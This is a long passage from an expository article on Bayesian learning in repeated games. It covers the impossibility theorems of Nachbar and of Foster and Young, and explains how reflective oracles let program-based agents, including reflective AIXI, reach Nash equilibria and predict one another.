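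The fixed minimum probability in the purity condition closes this gap, but it makes the condition stronger than the 1997 version, in which the minimum could vary from one history or strategy to another. Nachbar writes that he knows of no interesting class that satisfies the older condition and violates the newer one. A slightly modified version of the theorem still holds even if every strategy in a class occasionally errs, provided the probability of error is small enough.

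### Classes defined by programs

A natural way to choose a large class without favouring any equilibrium is to admit every strategy up to some level of complexity. The class could contain the strategies that remember only the last ten rounds, those that a machine with finite memory can carry out, or those that a program can carry out. All these classes satisfy caution, symmetry and purity. The pure strategies in each class are countable, so a prior can give every one of them positive weight, which makes them learnable. The theorem then implies that a player's best response is more complicated than anything in the class, however high the limit on complexity.

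For the class of all programs, this means that the best response is not computable, because the belief itself isn't computable. Nachbar points out that if a program could list the strategies in the belief with their weights, another program could update the weights, look many rounds ahead and find a nearly optimal move, because discounting makes distant rounds negligible. But Alan Turing's diagonal argument of 1936 shows that no program can list every computable strategy while leaving out all the programs that sometimes fail to produce a move.

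A player with computable beliefs can compute an ε-best response, but only because its beliefs exclude some computable strategies. If it considers only opponents with finite memory, for example, its own best response may need unlimited memory. When both players reason this way, each plays a strategy to which the other assigns zero probability. In 1985, Philip Dawid described a related problem in statistics, in which a Bayesian who considers a broad set of random processes possible will make forecasts more complicated than any process in the set.

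Nachbar claims only that failure can't be ruled out, not that play must go badly, and the best-known inconsistent model does fairly well in matching pennies. In this model, called fictitious play, each player believes that the other plays H with some fixed but unknown probability. Suppose a matcher who started with a uniform prior over this probability has seen 60 heads in 100 rounds. It forecasts H with probability 61/102, or about 0.6, and plays H for certain. Unless the mismatcher is exactly indifferent, it also plays H or T for certain, so the matcher's forecast is wrong by at least 0.4.

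Over time, each player's forecast approaches 50% and the overall frequencies of moves approach those of the equilibrium, although neither player randomises. An observer who only counted moves would think the players had learned the equilibrium. But in some larger games even the frequencies keep cycling, in patterns that an outside analyst could spot but the players miss. Learning rules that do not use a prior aim directly for guarantees about such averages.

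### Coordination games

An evil twin in matching pennies has a good reason to behave as it does, since it wins whenever its opponent loses. In many other games, the evil twin also harms itself. Norman (2022) shows this with the following game in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*.

| | Column plays H | Column plays T |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays H** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Row plays T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

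The evil twin of a row player who always plays H is a column player who always plays H. Both earn 0 forever, although the column player could earn 2 a round by switching to T. A column player who best-responded to accurate forecasts would not keep playing H, so the row player doesn't need to be able to learn the evil twin's strategy.

Norman therefore replaces learnability with a weaker condition, optimizing learnability, which requires players to learn only the play that near-best responses in the class produce. He proves that this condition and consistency together are enough for play to approach an approximate equilibrium. His measure of closeness gives little weight to events that players could observe only in the distant future, so in that respect his result is weaker than Kalai and Lehrer's from 1993.

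Whether the conflict disappears depends on how much a player gets when its opponent responds optimally to its move. In the game above, if the row player always plays H, the opponent's best response is T, and the row player gets 2. This is more than its minmax payoff of 2/3, so a predictable row player is safe against an opponent who acts in its own interest. In matching pennies, the best response to H is also T, but the matcher gets −1, which is below its minmax payoff of 0. Norman calls such an opponent an "evil genius" because it harms the other player by pursuing its own interest.

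One of Norman's two positive examples is a coordination game in which both players choose from the same actions, and a pair of actions is an equilibrium exactly when the two match. Each player has a uniform prior over opponent strategies that depend only on a fixed number of recent rounds. In one pair of these strategies, both players randomise until they choose the same action, then keep repeating it. With two actions and fair coins, the probability that they still haven't matched after ten rounds is 1/1024. Norman shows that if the memory is long enough, this pair can be combined with near-best responses so that play settles on matching actions and both players learn to predict it.

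The class still contains strategies that would mismatch forever, and a player facing one of them might never learn to respond well. This is a failure under Nachbar's version of learnability but not under Norman's, because the players' actual strategies lead to endless mismatching with probability zero. The argument requires players to know a limit on how far back their opponents' strategies look. It also shows only that some near-best responses are suitable, so players with the same beliefs could choose others.

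Norman's other example comes from a 2000 paper by Alvaro Sandroni about players who expect their opponents to reciprocate cooperation. In the game above, such beliefs can make it optimal to cooperate in every round (the row player chooses H and the column player T), and each player becomes confident that the other will keep cooperating.

This greatly reduces the reach of Nachbar's theorem. Norman proves that the impossibility still holds under optimizing learnability in games like matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors if the players are impatient enough. He also proves it for any degree of patience when every near-best response in the class gives every action positive probability after every history. The remaining difficulty is with equilibria in which players must randomise.

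### Payoffs that only one player knows

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, proved an impossibility theorem for such equilibria without assuming anything about the structure of the players' beliefs. They start from matching pennies played for one dollar a round, and assume that each player values every dollar equally. The players know this game's only equilibrium, so rational play and prediction are compatible. Foster and Young then replace the dollars with prizes. If both players, A and B, choose heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both choose tails, B buys A a milkshake. If A chooses heads and B tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A chooses tails and B heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

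Suppose first that the players care only about the current round, and that after ten rounds B has alternated between T and H, ending with H. If A expects B to play T next, A plays T for certain. If B is a good forecaster, it expects this and plays H, so A's forecast was wrong. If both players forecast accurately, at least one of them must randomise, and a rational player randomises only if its two moves have exactly the same expected value.

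Foster and Young suppose that the history of the ten rounds leads B to expect H from A with probability 0.127. If *u* stands for B's utility, B is indifferent only if

0.127 × *u*(buying the cone) + 0.873 × *u*(eating the chips) = 0.127 × *u*(drinking the Coke) + 0.873 × *u*(buying the shake).

Nature draws B's utilities from a continuous distribution before the game starts. B's forecast depends on its initial beliefs and on the moves both players have made, and there are only 4^10, or about a million, possible histories of ten rounds. Each history yields one forecast and therefore one such equation. Because the distribution is continuous, the utilities satisfy any given equation with probability zero, and the probability that they satisfy at least one of a million is also zero. There are countably many finite histories, so the probability is still zero over all rounds. James Jordan used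 this argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future.

B is indifferent between its moves only if it forecasts one exact probability of H. If its utilities are −0.98 for buying the cone, 0.99 for eating the chips, 1.03 for drinking the Coke and −1.01 for buying the shake, that probability is 2/4.01, or about 0.49875. If B forecasts 0.49 instead, it plays one of its moves for certain.

### The 2001 theorem

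Foster and Young's theorem covers players who care about the future, with any discount factors below 1. It starts from a two-player game with finitely many actions in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and in which every equilibrium gives all actions positive probability. Each payoff receives a small independent random adjustment between −λ/2 and λ/2, drawn once from a continuous distribution. The players know the distribution and their own payoffs, but not each other's. They are perfectly rational and may learn by any rule that uses only the observed actions. If λ is small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs, the following holds with probability one:

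- Someone never learns to predict. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts of the opponent's next-round probabilities goes to zero.
- Play fails to come close to Nash equilibrium, meaning that the average squared distance between the players' probabilities and those that occur in some equilibrium of the repeated game does not go to zero.

Foster and Young write that players "almost never" learn to predict their opponents even approximately or come close to an equilibrium. The phrase refers to the probability of success over the whole game, not to the share of rounds in which forecasts are accurate. According to the published abstract, forecasts differ substantially from the true probabilities a positive fraction of the time.

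The proof is harder when players are patient, because a player may accept a loss now for a gain later, and the condition for its indifference no longer reduces to a linear equation. Foster and Young work through the case of matching pennies.

1. Suppose both players learn to predict. Since one player's gain is nearly the other's loss, their accurate forecasts can't both promise large gains. Each can also guarantee nearly 0 by tossing coins. Neither player can therefore expect much more than 0 from the rest of the game.
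2. If one player were about to choose a move almost for certain, the other could win the next round and toss coins afterwards, which would earn more than step 1 allows. Both players must therefore randomise, and the same reasoning applies after every continuation for as many rounds as one likes, say *m*.
3. A player who randomises in all *m* rounds must be indifferent between playing H throughout and playing T throughout, with optimal play afterwards in both cases. If its payoffs for H rise, the first plan gains on the second. The payoffs also affect what happens after round *m*, but this effect carries a weight of only δ^*m*, which is about 0.005 when δ = 0.9 and *m* = 50. With the player's other payoffs fixed, at most one level of its payoffs for H leaves it indifferent, and a draw from a continuous distribution hits that level with probability zero.

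The theorem extends to some games with more players and actions. Foster and Young also consider adjustments drawn from a normal distribution, which can take any value. These have a small positive probability of turning any finite game into one similar to matching pennies, so no finite game entirely avoids the problem.

However, the standard of prediction is demanding. Jordan showed that players' forecasts converge to the set of equilibria if their beliefs correctly reflect the distribution of payoffs and everything that play has revealed. This is consistent with Foster and Young's theorem because such a player averages over all the opponents it might be facing, some of whom would play H for certain and others T. The average may be exactly right given what the player can know, yet wrong about the particular opponent. Nachbar notes that learning is compatible with this kind of apparent randomness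 if it means predicting how an opponent's strategy depends on its private payoffs.

Foster and Young's result is also compatible with Kalai and Lehrer's corollary on private payoffs, which requires every type of opponent to have positive probability. When payoffs come from a continuous distribution, each exact set of payoffs has probability zero, so the corollary does not apply.

### Randomising strategies and countable payoffs

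Foster and Young's conclusion holds for almost all payoffs, so it allows exceptions with total probability zero. Any countable set of payoff tables has probability zero under a continuous distribution, so learning might succeed for every table in such a set. This is plausible because there are countably many histories, and therefore countably many forecasts, which can make players exactly indifferent for a countable set of payoffs but not for a continuous range. The payoff tables that a program can compute exactly form a countable set, because there are only countably many programs.

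Nachbar's theorem applies even when everyone knows the payoffs exactly, but it requires purity, meaning that a class containing a strategy that sometimes randomises must also contain a pure version, which follows the same pattern but picks a fixed action wherever the original would randomise. Nachbar argues that the pure version is simpler, so a class that admits strategies in order of complexity should admit it first. The theorem doesn't cover classes that lack the pure version of some randomising strategy. A class containing only fair coin tossing is a trivial example, and the theorem doesn't determine whether a rich class of this kind can also be learnable and consistent.

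In such a class, a player who is indifferent between H and T might have to randomise with one particular probability, even though playing H for certain would earn just as much. The grain of truth property allows this, but the player's payoffs don't favour that best response over the others, so something else has to select it. The reflective-oracle construction avoids both theorems by using such randomising strategies and a countable set of payoffs.

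## Reflective oracles and the machine that contradicts its own prediction

A program can ask a predictor whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. It can ask about itself because Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result of computability theory, guarantees that it can contain a full description of its own code.

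A predictor that always gives the same answer to the same question is wrong about this program. If it answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it answers no, the program always outputs 1. More computing power doesn't help, because the program contradicts whatever answer it gets. Simulating the program doesn't help either, because the program consults the predictor, which then has to start the simulation again and never finishes.

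The halting oracle has the same problem, and Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that every oracle with fixed answers does too. No program that uses such an oracle can compute the best predictor for all the programs that use it.

A predictor that can randomize its answers can be right about the program. Suppose it answers yes with probability *x*, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. The predictor must always answer yes if 1 − *x* is above 1/2 and always answer no if it is below 1/2, but may give either answer if it is exactly 1/2. Only *x* = 1/2 meets these requirements.

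- If *x* is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The predictor should then answer yes for certain, so *x* should be 1.
- If *x* is above 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability below 1/2. The predictor should then answer no for certain, so *x* should be 0.
- If *x* is 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Either answer is acceptable, so the predictor may toss a fair coin.

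The predictor is consistent only if it answers yes with probability 0.5. If it answered yes 40% of the time, for example, the program would output 1 with probability 0.6, so the correct answer would be yes and the predictor would be wrong 60% of the time.

The same reasoning works for other thresholds. If the program asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 0.3, and again does the opposite of the answer, the predictor must answer yes with probability 0.7, and the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3. If the program instead does what the predictor says, then always yes, always no, and a fair coin flip are all consistent answers at the threshold 1/2, so consistency alone does not determine the predictor's answer.

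### The definition

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) use the self-contradicting program as their first example of what a predictor of this kind can handle. They define an oracle that answers questions about programs that may toss coins and may query the same oracle. In later papers, a query consists of a program *T*, an input, and a threshold *p*, a fraction between 0 and 1. Roughly, the oracle reports whether *T* outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than *p*. The 2015 definition leaves out the input, since it can be written into the program's description. Listing it separately is convenient for games, where the input is the history of play.

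The oracle is reflective if, for every program and input, there is a number *q*, the cutoff, that meets these conditions:

- *q* is at least the probability that *T* outputs 1, and at most one minus the probability that *T* outputs 0.
- If *p* is below *q*, the oracle answers yes for certain.
- If *p* is above *q*, the oracle answers no for certain.
- If *p* equals *q*, the oracle may answer yes with any probability.

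When a program is certain to output 1 or 0, the two bounds on *q* coincide, and the cutoff is the probability that the program outputs 1. For the self-contradicting program the cutoff is 1/2, which is exactly the threshold the program asks about. Leike and colleagues point out that every reflective oracle must answer 1 to this query with probability 1/2. The definition by itself permits any probability at a cutoff, but here the program's own behaviour rules out every other value.

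The oracle uses fresh randomness for each query, so a program that repeats a query may get a different answer when the probability it asks about equals the threshold. Suppose a program queries the oracle twice about itself at the threshold 1/2 and outputs 1 only if both answers are no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *x*, the program outputs 1 with probability (1 − *x*)², which has to equal 1/2 by the same reasoning as before. So *x* must be 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. The oracle's probabilities can therefore be irrational, even though thresholds are always rational.

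A program can find any cutoff *q* to any desired accuracy by binary search. It queries the oracle at the threshold 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range in this way. Ten queries determine *q* to within 1/1024. If a threshold equals *q*, the answer is random, but *q* then lies at the edge of the remaining range and later queries still close in on it. The search never runs the program it queries about, so it avoids the endless regress that makes simulation fail.

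A program cannot learn after finitely many queries that a cutoff is exactly 1/2. Wyeth and colleagues explain that this is how a reflective oracle avoids the usual diagonal argument. To contradict its exact forecast, a program would need to know which side of 1/2 the forecast lies on, and the oracle's answer is unreliable in the one case where the contradiction would arise.

### Programs that may never halt

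Some programs run forever without producing an output, and no general method can identify them all. The main definition in *Reflective Oracles* covers only programs that are certain to halt. The appendix covers the rest, using the two bounds on *q* given above.

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and runs forever with probability 0.3. Its cutoff can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. In effect, the oracle divides the 0.3 probability of running forever between the two outputs. The table shows the answers of two oracles that divide it differently.

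| Threshold | Oracle with cutoff 0.6 | Oracle with cutoff 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | Yes or no, at random | Yes |
| 0.7 | No | Yes |
| 0.9 | No | No |

Both oracles may be reflective. Every reflective oracle must agree with them at the thresholds 0.4 and 0.9.

The oracle can also be used to replace the original program with one that is certain to halt, as *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) describes. The new program queries the oracle about the original at the threshold 1/2 and tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, it outputs the oracle's answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the coin lands tails, it moves to the next threshold in the binary search and repeats the procedure.

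With a cutoff of 0.6, the answers run yes, no, no, yes, yes, no, no and so on, which are the binary digits of 0.6. The chance of stopping at the first query is 1/2, at the second 1/4, and at the third 1/8. The probability of outputting 1 is therefore 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/32 + …, which equals 0.6. The new program needs two tosses on average, and it produces each output at least as often as the original did. Researchers call the resulting distribution the completion of the original program.

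jessicata (2015) recounts in *Forum Digest*, a summary of the online posts where the idea developed, that an earlier version of the oracle had to return 0 for any program that did not halt under every possible oracle. The later version lets the answer depend on the probability of not halting, which made it much simpler to define a form of Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI relies on. The 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues loosens the definition further by letting the oracle randomise at every threshold between the two bounds, so there need not be a single cutoff. Wyeth and colleagues return to the stricter definition, partly because it extends more easily to programs with more than two outputs. These programs have one cutoff for each output, and the cutoffs must sum to one.

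A program that never outputs anything is compatible with every cutoff from 0 to 1, so the oracle's answers about it can look just like answers about a program that halts. Leike and colleagues prove that no single program that works with every reflective oracle can decide which programs halt. A particular reflective oracle may still contain a lot of extra information, because the cutoffs of a looping program are arbitrary and their digits can encode anything. Wyeth and colleagues note that every probability distribution over sequences, however complicated, is computable with some reflective oracle.

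### Why a reflective oracle exists

Programs can query the oracle about programs that query it about other programs, and these chains can loop back, so it is not obvious that one oracle can answer every query consistently. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that games have Nash equilibria, to prove that such an oracle exists.

The proof starts with candidates, most of which are wrong. Each candidate consists of two countably infinite lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The first list gives, for each program and threshold, the probability that the oracle answers yes. The second gives a forecast for each program, which is the claimed probability that the program outputs 1. A "program" here includes the current contents of its memory, so a program that has run for one step counts as a different program with its own forecast.

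The next step is to define a rule that takes a candidate and returns its corrected versions. The rule corrects the oracle's answers by comparing the candidate's forecast with the threshold. The corrected answer is yes with probability 1 if the forecast is higher, and no with probability 1 if it is lower. If the two are equal, the answer can be yes with any probability. The rule corrects the forecasts by looking one step ahead.

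- If the program halts now, its corrected forecast is 1 if it outputs 1, and 0 if it outputs 0. After any other output, the forecast may be anything.
- If the program takes an ordinary step, its corrected forecast is the candidate's forecast for the program it turns into.
- If the program tosses a coin, its corrected forecast is the average of the forecasts for the two possible continuations, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
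- If the program queries the oracle, the corrected forecast is the same kind of average, weighted by the candidate's probabilities of yes and no.

A candidate may have many corrected versions because some entries are free. The goal is to find a candidate that is one of its own corrected versions.

Repeating the correction does not always lead to a fixed point. We can see this with the self-contradicting program if, for simplicity, we treat everything it does as a single step. Suppose the first candidate answers yes and forecasts an output of 1, both with probability 1. The first correction keeps the answer yes but changes the forecast to 0. The next corrections give no and 0, then no and 1, then yes and 1 again, so the cycle of four repeats forever. The candidate that answers yes with probability 1/2 and gives an output of 1 a probability of 1/2 is a fixed point. Its forecast equals the threshold,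 so the correction is allowed to keep the random answer, which again gives a forecast of 1/2.

Kakutani's theorem shows, without a search, that such a point exists. The infinite-dimensional version, which Ky Fan published in 1952, has three requirements.

The set of candidates must be convex and compact. It is convex because averaging two lists of numbers between 0 and 1 gives another such list. It is compact because every infinite sequence of candidates has a subsequence that converges to a candidate. Here a sequence converges if each entry converges, even if some entries take far longer than others.

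Each candidate's set of corrected versions must be non-empty, closed and convex. It is, because the rule either fixes an entry at one number or lets it take any value from 0 to 1. Without its coin, the oracle could only answer yes or no for certain, so the only permitted values at the cutoff would be 0 and 1, and the set would not be convex.

The correction rule must also have a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of candidates approaches a limit, and a corrected version of each approaches a limit too, then the second limit is a corrected version of the first. The forecasts meet this condition because each is an average of a few entries, and averages change smoothly. For the oracle's answers, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a program's forecasts are 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on. The corrected answer is yes every time, so yes must also be permitted at the limit, where the forecast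 is exactly 0.5. Forecasts that approach 0.5 from below require that no be permitted there as well. If the oracle had to answer no at equality, as a literal reading of "greater than *p*" would require, the condition would fail.

With these conditions in place, the theorem guarantees a fixed point, a candidate that is among its own corrected versions. Its forecasts are valid cutoffs because, for every program and every *n*, the forecast is at least the probability that the program outputs 1 within *n* steps, and at most one minus the probability that it outputs 0 within *n* steps. For *n* = 0 these bounds are 0 and 1, and every forecast lies between them. If the bounds hold for every program at *n* steps, they hold at *n* + 1, because a program's forecast and its two probabilities are averages, with the same weights, of those for its continuations. As *n* grows, the bounds approach the ones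 in the definition. The fixed point answers yes below the forecast and no above it, so it is a reflective oracle with the forecasts as its cutoffs.

The theorem gives no method for computing the fixed point, though a later construction approximates a reflective oracle ever more closely. The proof also lets one fix the oracle's answers to any set of queries in advance and still find answers that are reflective for the rest.

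### A three-player game that solves the paradox

For a finite list of queries, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano give a more elementary proof, which constructs a game and takes the oracle's answers from a Nash equilibrium of that game. Each program may call the oracle only on queries from the list, and the number of calls it makes must be bounded. With *n* queries on the list and at most *B* calls per program, the game has *n*(2*B* + 1) players, so the game for the self-contradicting program has three.

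The main player chooses yes or no, and its probability of choosing yes becomes the oracle's probability of answering yes. Choosing no gives a payoff of 1/2, the threshold. The payoff for choosing yes should be the probability that the program outputs 1, which depends on the main player's own probability of choosing yes. Payoffs in a game can depend only on the players' actions, so the game includes a copy player whose probability of choosing yes equals the main player's in every equilibrium. When the main player chooses yes, its payoff is 1 if the copy chooses no and 0 if the copy chooses yes.

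An auxiliary player ensures that the copy says yes with the same probability as the main player. The copy earns 1 if its action matches the auxiliary player's. The auxiliary player earns 1 if its action matches the main player's and the copy's doesn't. If the copy said yes more often than the main player, the auxiliary player would do best to say no, and the copy would then switch to no. The reverse holds if the copy said yes less often. The main player is indifferent only when both probabilities are 1/2.

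### A player that makes a single query

A player can also use the same oracle to choose actions. Suppose the player has two actions, 0 and 1, and a program that simulates the world and returns the player's payoff, between 0 and 1, for either action. The player could run the program many times for each action and compare the average payoffs, but if the world contains another player doing the same thing, the two simulations would call each other forever.

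Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use a comparison program instead. It simulates the world once with action 1 and once with action 0, then outputs 1 with probability (*d* + 1)/2, where *d* is the first payoff minus the second. Averaged over the world's randomness, this probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff, and below 1/2 exactly when action 0 does.

The player gives the oracle a description of the comparison program, without running it, and asks whether the program would output 1 with probability above 1/2. It takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. Suppose action 0 brings $20 and action 1 brings $15, which count as payoffs of 1 and 0.75. The comparison program then outputs 1 with probability 0.375. Since this is below 1/2, the oracle is certain to answer no, and the player takes the $20. If the two actions have equal expected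 payoffs, the oracle may randomise, and either action is optimal.

A player with more than two actions compares them in turn, first action 0 with action 1, then the better of those with action 2, and so on. A player who is unsure which world it is in uses a simulation that draws one of its hypotheses at random, with probabilities equal to its beliefs, and then runs that hypothesis. The comparison then gives the action with the highest expected payoff under those beliefs.

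### Two machines play matching pennies

In matching pennies, let action 1 be heads and action 0 be tails, and let a win give a reward of 1 and a loss a reward of 0. Suppose the oracle's answers make the matcher play heads with probability *m* and the mismatcher play heads with probability *k*.

For the matcher, heads wins with probability *k* and tails with probability 1 − *k*. The average difference is 2*k* − 1, so its comparison program outputs 1 with probability *k*. For the mismatcher, heads wins with probability 1 − *m* and tails with probability *m*, so its comparison program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *m*. The matcher's query therefore tests whether *k* is above 1/2, and the mismatcher's query tests whether *m* is below 1/2.

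If *k* were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes to the matcher, so *m* would be 1. It would then always answer no to the mismatcher, so *k* would be 0, which is a contradiction. If *k* were below 1/2, then *m* would be 0 and *k* would be 1, another contradiction. So *k* must be 1/2. *m* must also be 1/2, because otherwise the oracle would give the mismatcher a definite answer and *k* would be 0 or 1. These two probabilities form the game's only Nash equilibrium.

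In any one-round game with finitely many players, two actions each, and payoffs that are fractions, the machines' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their queries reflectively. In a Nash equilibrium, a player uses an action only if no other action earns more, and a reflective oracle imposes the same condition through its answers. Every reflective oracle therefore yields an equilibrium. Every equilibrium also comes from some reflective oracle, because one can fix the answers to the players' queries at the equilibrium probabilities and fill in the remaining answers. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the machines play.

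### The opponent as a subroutine

*Reflective Oracles* describes the world without the list of players that game theory usually starts with. The world is a program that calls two other programs, whose outputs affect what happens. When the matcher's comparison program simulates the world, it replaces the matcher's own output with heads or tails and runs everything else as written. This includes the mismatcher, which it runs like any physical process in that world. Each player makes only one oracle call, so the simulation can't get stuck running the mismatcher.

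The programs refer to each other in a circle. The matcher's comparison program contains the mismatcher, which contains the description of its own comparison program, which contains the matcher. Kleene's theorem permits such circular descriptions, and the oracle answers queries about them without expanding them. But all the players must use the same oracle, because the definition of a reflective oracle covers only programs that query that same oracle.

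Replacing only the player's own output follows causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, with the earlier payoffs divided by 4 and defection as action 1, defecting always earns 1/4 more than cooperating. The comparison program therefore outputs 1 with probability 5/8, so the oracle always answers yes and both machines defect, even if they run identical code. Each simulation changes one machine's action, while the other machine's action still comes from its own oracle query, so the comparison doesn't take into account that two copies would choose alike.

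### Who tosses the coin

In matching pennies, each machine sends the oracle one query and acts on the answer, with no instruction to randomise. The machines behave randomly only because the oracle's answers are random, and the oracle randomises only because the probability in each query equals the cutoff.

Suppose instead that the matcher earns 1 for matching on heads but only 1/2 for matching on tails, while the mismatcher's payoffs stay the same. If the mismatcher plays heads with probability *k*, heads earns the matcher *k* on average and tails earns (1 − *k*)/2. These are equal when *k* is 1/3. The mismatcher still compares 1 − *m* with *m*, where *m* is the probability that the matcher plays heads, so *m* must still be 1/2. In equilibrium, then, the matcher plays heads half the time and the mismatcher plays heads a third of the time.

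The mismatcher's code and payoffs haven't changed, and against an opponent who tosses a fair coin it wins half the time whatever it does, so it has no reason of its own to prefer a probability of 1/3 to 1/2 or to 1. The oracle answers its query with probability 1/3 because any other probability would give the matcher a definite best action. The matcher would then take that action, and the mismatcher's query would no longer fall on the cutoff.

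Foster and Young's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the payoffs here are fractions written into a program rather than drawn from a continuous range, and the oracle's answers depend on the payoff table.

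## Universal Bayesian players in a known repeated game

The matcher in that game has a description of the mismatcher's program when it chooses its move. Players in a repeated game usually have no such description and must learn from one another's moves. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to give every player a belief that covers all the strategies a program could carry out, including those of opponents who reason the same way. The setting is that of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, in which each player knows its own payoffs and sees every move. Players who must also learn the rules of the game need a different method.

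### A complete list of strategies

Every program can query the same fixed reflective oracle. The class consists of all strategies that such a program can carry out by reading the history of play and outputting an action. It contains every strategy an ordinary program can compute, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and coin tossing. It also contains strategies that need the oracle, such as those of the machines in the one-round games.

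A player needs a list of the computable strategies to form a prior over them. Any complete list that an ordinary program can produce also includes programs that run forever after some histories.

The oracle completes every such program so that the program's probabilities for the next action sum to one, which means nothing has to be removed. An output that is not an action counts as a failure to answer.

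Wyeth and colleagues therefore take an ordinary list of all programs and replace each program with its completion. Every entry is now a proper strategy, and it belongs to the class because a program can find the completed probabilities by binary search. The list includes every strategy in the class, because completion doesn't change a program that always answers. Some strategies appear many times, which does no harm. Two programs that never answer may have different completions, so that one becomes "always defect" and the other tit-for-tat.

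### Looking many rounds ahead

The class must also contain best responses. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if a program with the oracle can estimate an environment's probabilities as accurately as desired, the class contains an optimal strategy for that environment.

The player first needs the value of each action, which is the highest expected discounted payoff it can obtain after taking that action. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, values are scaled to the same range, and δ = 0.9, then payoffs more than 44 rounds ahead contribute less than 0.01 to the value. A program can therefore estimate the value to within 0.01 by checking every possible course of the next 44 rounds. If two players have two actions each, there are about 3 × 10^26 such courses, but the class puts no limit on running time.

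A program can choose between actions worth 0.62 and 0.60 by estimating their values. If the two values are exactly equal, no estimate can show this, so a program that keeps calculating until it finds which is better will never move. A program that stops early will sometimes pick the slightly worse action, so it guarantees only an ε-best response.

The oracle breaks the tie as in a one-round game, by answering a query about a program that compares the two actions' values. Here, those values cover the rest of the game.

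The comparison program must output 1 with exactly the right probability even though it can only estimate that probability. It tosses coins to generate the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1 while refining its estimate. It stops once the digits and the estimate are precise enough to show whether the random number is above or below the probability, and it outputs 1 if the number is below. The two are equal with probability zero, so the program stops with probability one.

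Leike and colleagues say that the 2015 paper on reflective variants of AIXI stated this result without proof, and they supply one. They add that an optimal strategy without randomness always exists, but that a program with the oracle typically cannot carry it out.

The result also extends the equilibria of one-round games to any game with computable rules, including games that never repeat. Kleene's theorem lets each player's program contain descriptions of all the others, so each player can respond optimally to the rest. The resulting strategies form a subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium, meaning that each remains optimal even after histories that never occur. But these players know one another's programs from the start, so they have nothing to learn.

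### Drawing a strategy and rejecting it

A player who does not know its opponent's program needs a belief over all the programs on the list. If a program with the oracle can estimate this belief's predictions, the player's best response is in the class. The mixture of all the strategies should therefore be a strategy in the class.

Fallenstein and colleagues' *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* took this step for a predictor of bit sequences. Solomonoff induction, the standard model of a universal predictor, mixes the forecasts of all programs, giving shorter programs more weight. It can't predict a sequence that depends on its own forecasts, because it is more powerful than any program in its mixture. Their earlier paper, *Reflective Oracles*, had suggested that a version with a reflective oracle could be one of the machines it predicts, and so could model a world that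 contains it.

The reflective version uses rejection sampling. Applied to an opponent's moves, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw a strategy from the list at random, with probabilities equal to the prior weights.
2. Calculate the probability that this strategy would have produced the opponent's moves so far.
3. Accept the strategy with that probability. Otherwise, return to step 1.
4. Output the accepted strategy's next move.

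For example, the earlier player gives weight 1/8 to an opponent who always cooperates and 7/8 to one who tosses a fair coin. After three cooperative moves, the program always accepts the first strategy when drawn and accepts the second with probability 1/8. On each attempt, it therefore draws and accepts the first with probability 8/64 and the second with probability 7/64. Among accepted strategies, the first has probability 8/15, as Bayes' rule requires.

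The oracle lets this predictor face an opponent that plays whichever move the predictor considers less likely. The earlier proof that no belief can dominate every strategy used an opponent of this kind, against which any belief has a log-loss of at least ln 2 nats a round. Here, however, the opponent is a program on the list, with some weight *w*, so the predictor's total excess log-loss is at most ln(1/*w*).

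Whenever the forecast differs from 1/2, the opponent's move is certain and the predictor gave it a probability below 1/2, which adds more than ln 2 to the predictor's loss. If *w* is 1/8, this happens in fewer than three rounds on average. In every other round, the forecast is exactly 1/2 and the opponent's move depends on the oracle's random answer. The total loss from these rounds is also limited, so the probabilities of the two answers must approach 1/2. In their slides, Fallenstein and colleagues use this case to illustrate the general theorem that the predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities in any environment that a program with the oracle can generate.

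They define a reflective AIXI in the same way, with hypotheses that include worlds containing other reflective AIXIs. According to the slides, such an agent "roughly" plays a Nash equilibrium once it learns that it is in one of these worlds. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the reflective AIXI's learning problem as realizable, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses. The original AIXI's learning problem is not realizable when it interacts with a copy of itself.

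### Weights that do not sum to one

Rejection sampling works if, for example, the first strategy on the list has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. A program can compute these weights exactly, and they sum to one.

Solomonoff induction and AIXI give simpler programs more weight. Leike and colleagues use the example 2^−*K*(*T*), where *K*(*T*) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the program *T*. As a computer searches for shorter descriptions, its estimate of a weight can rise but never fall, and no algorithm can determine in general when the search is finished.

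Simplicity weights sum to less than one, and no program can compute their sum, so there is no way to compute how much weight the estimates are still missing. If the weights summed to one, then once the estimates added up to 0.999, no true weight could exceed its estimate by more than 0.001.

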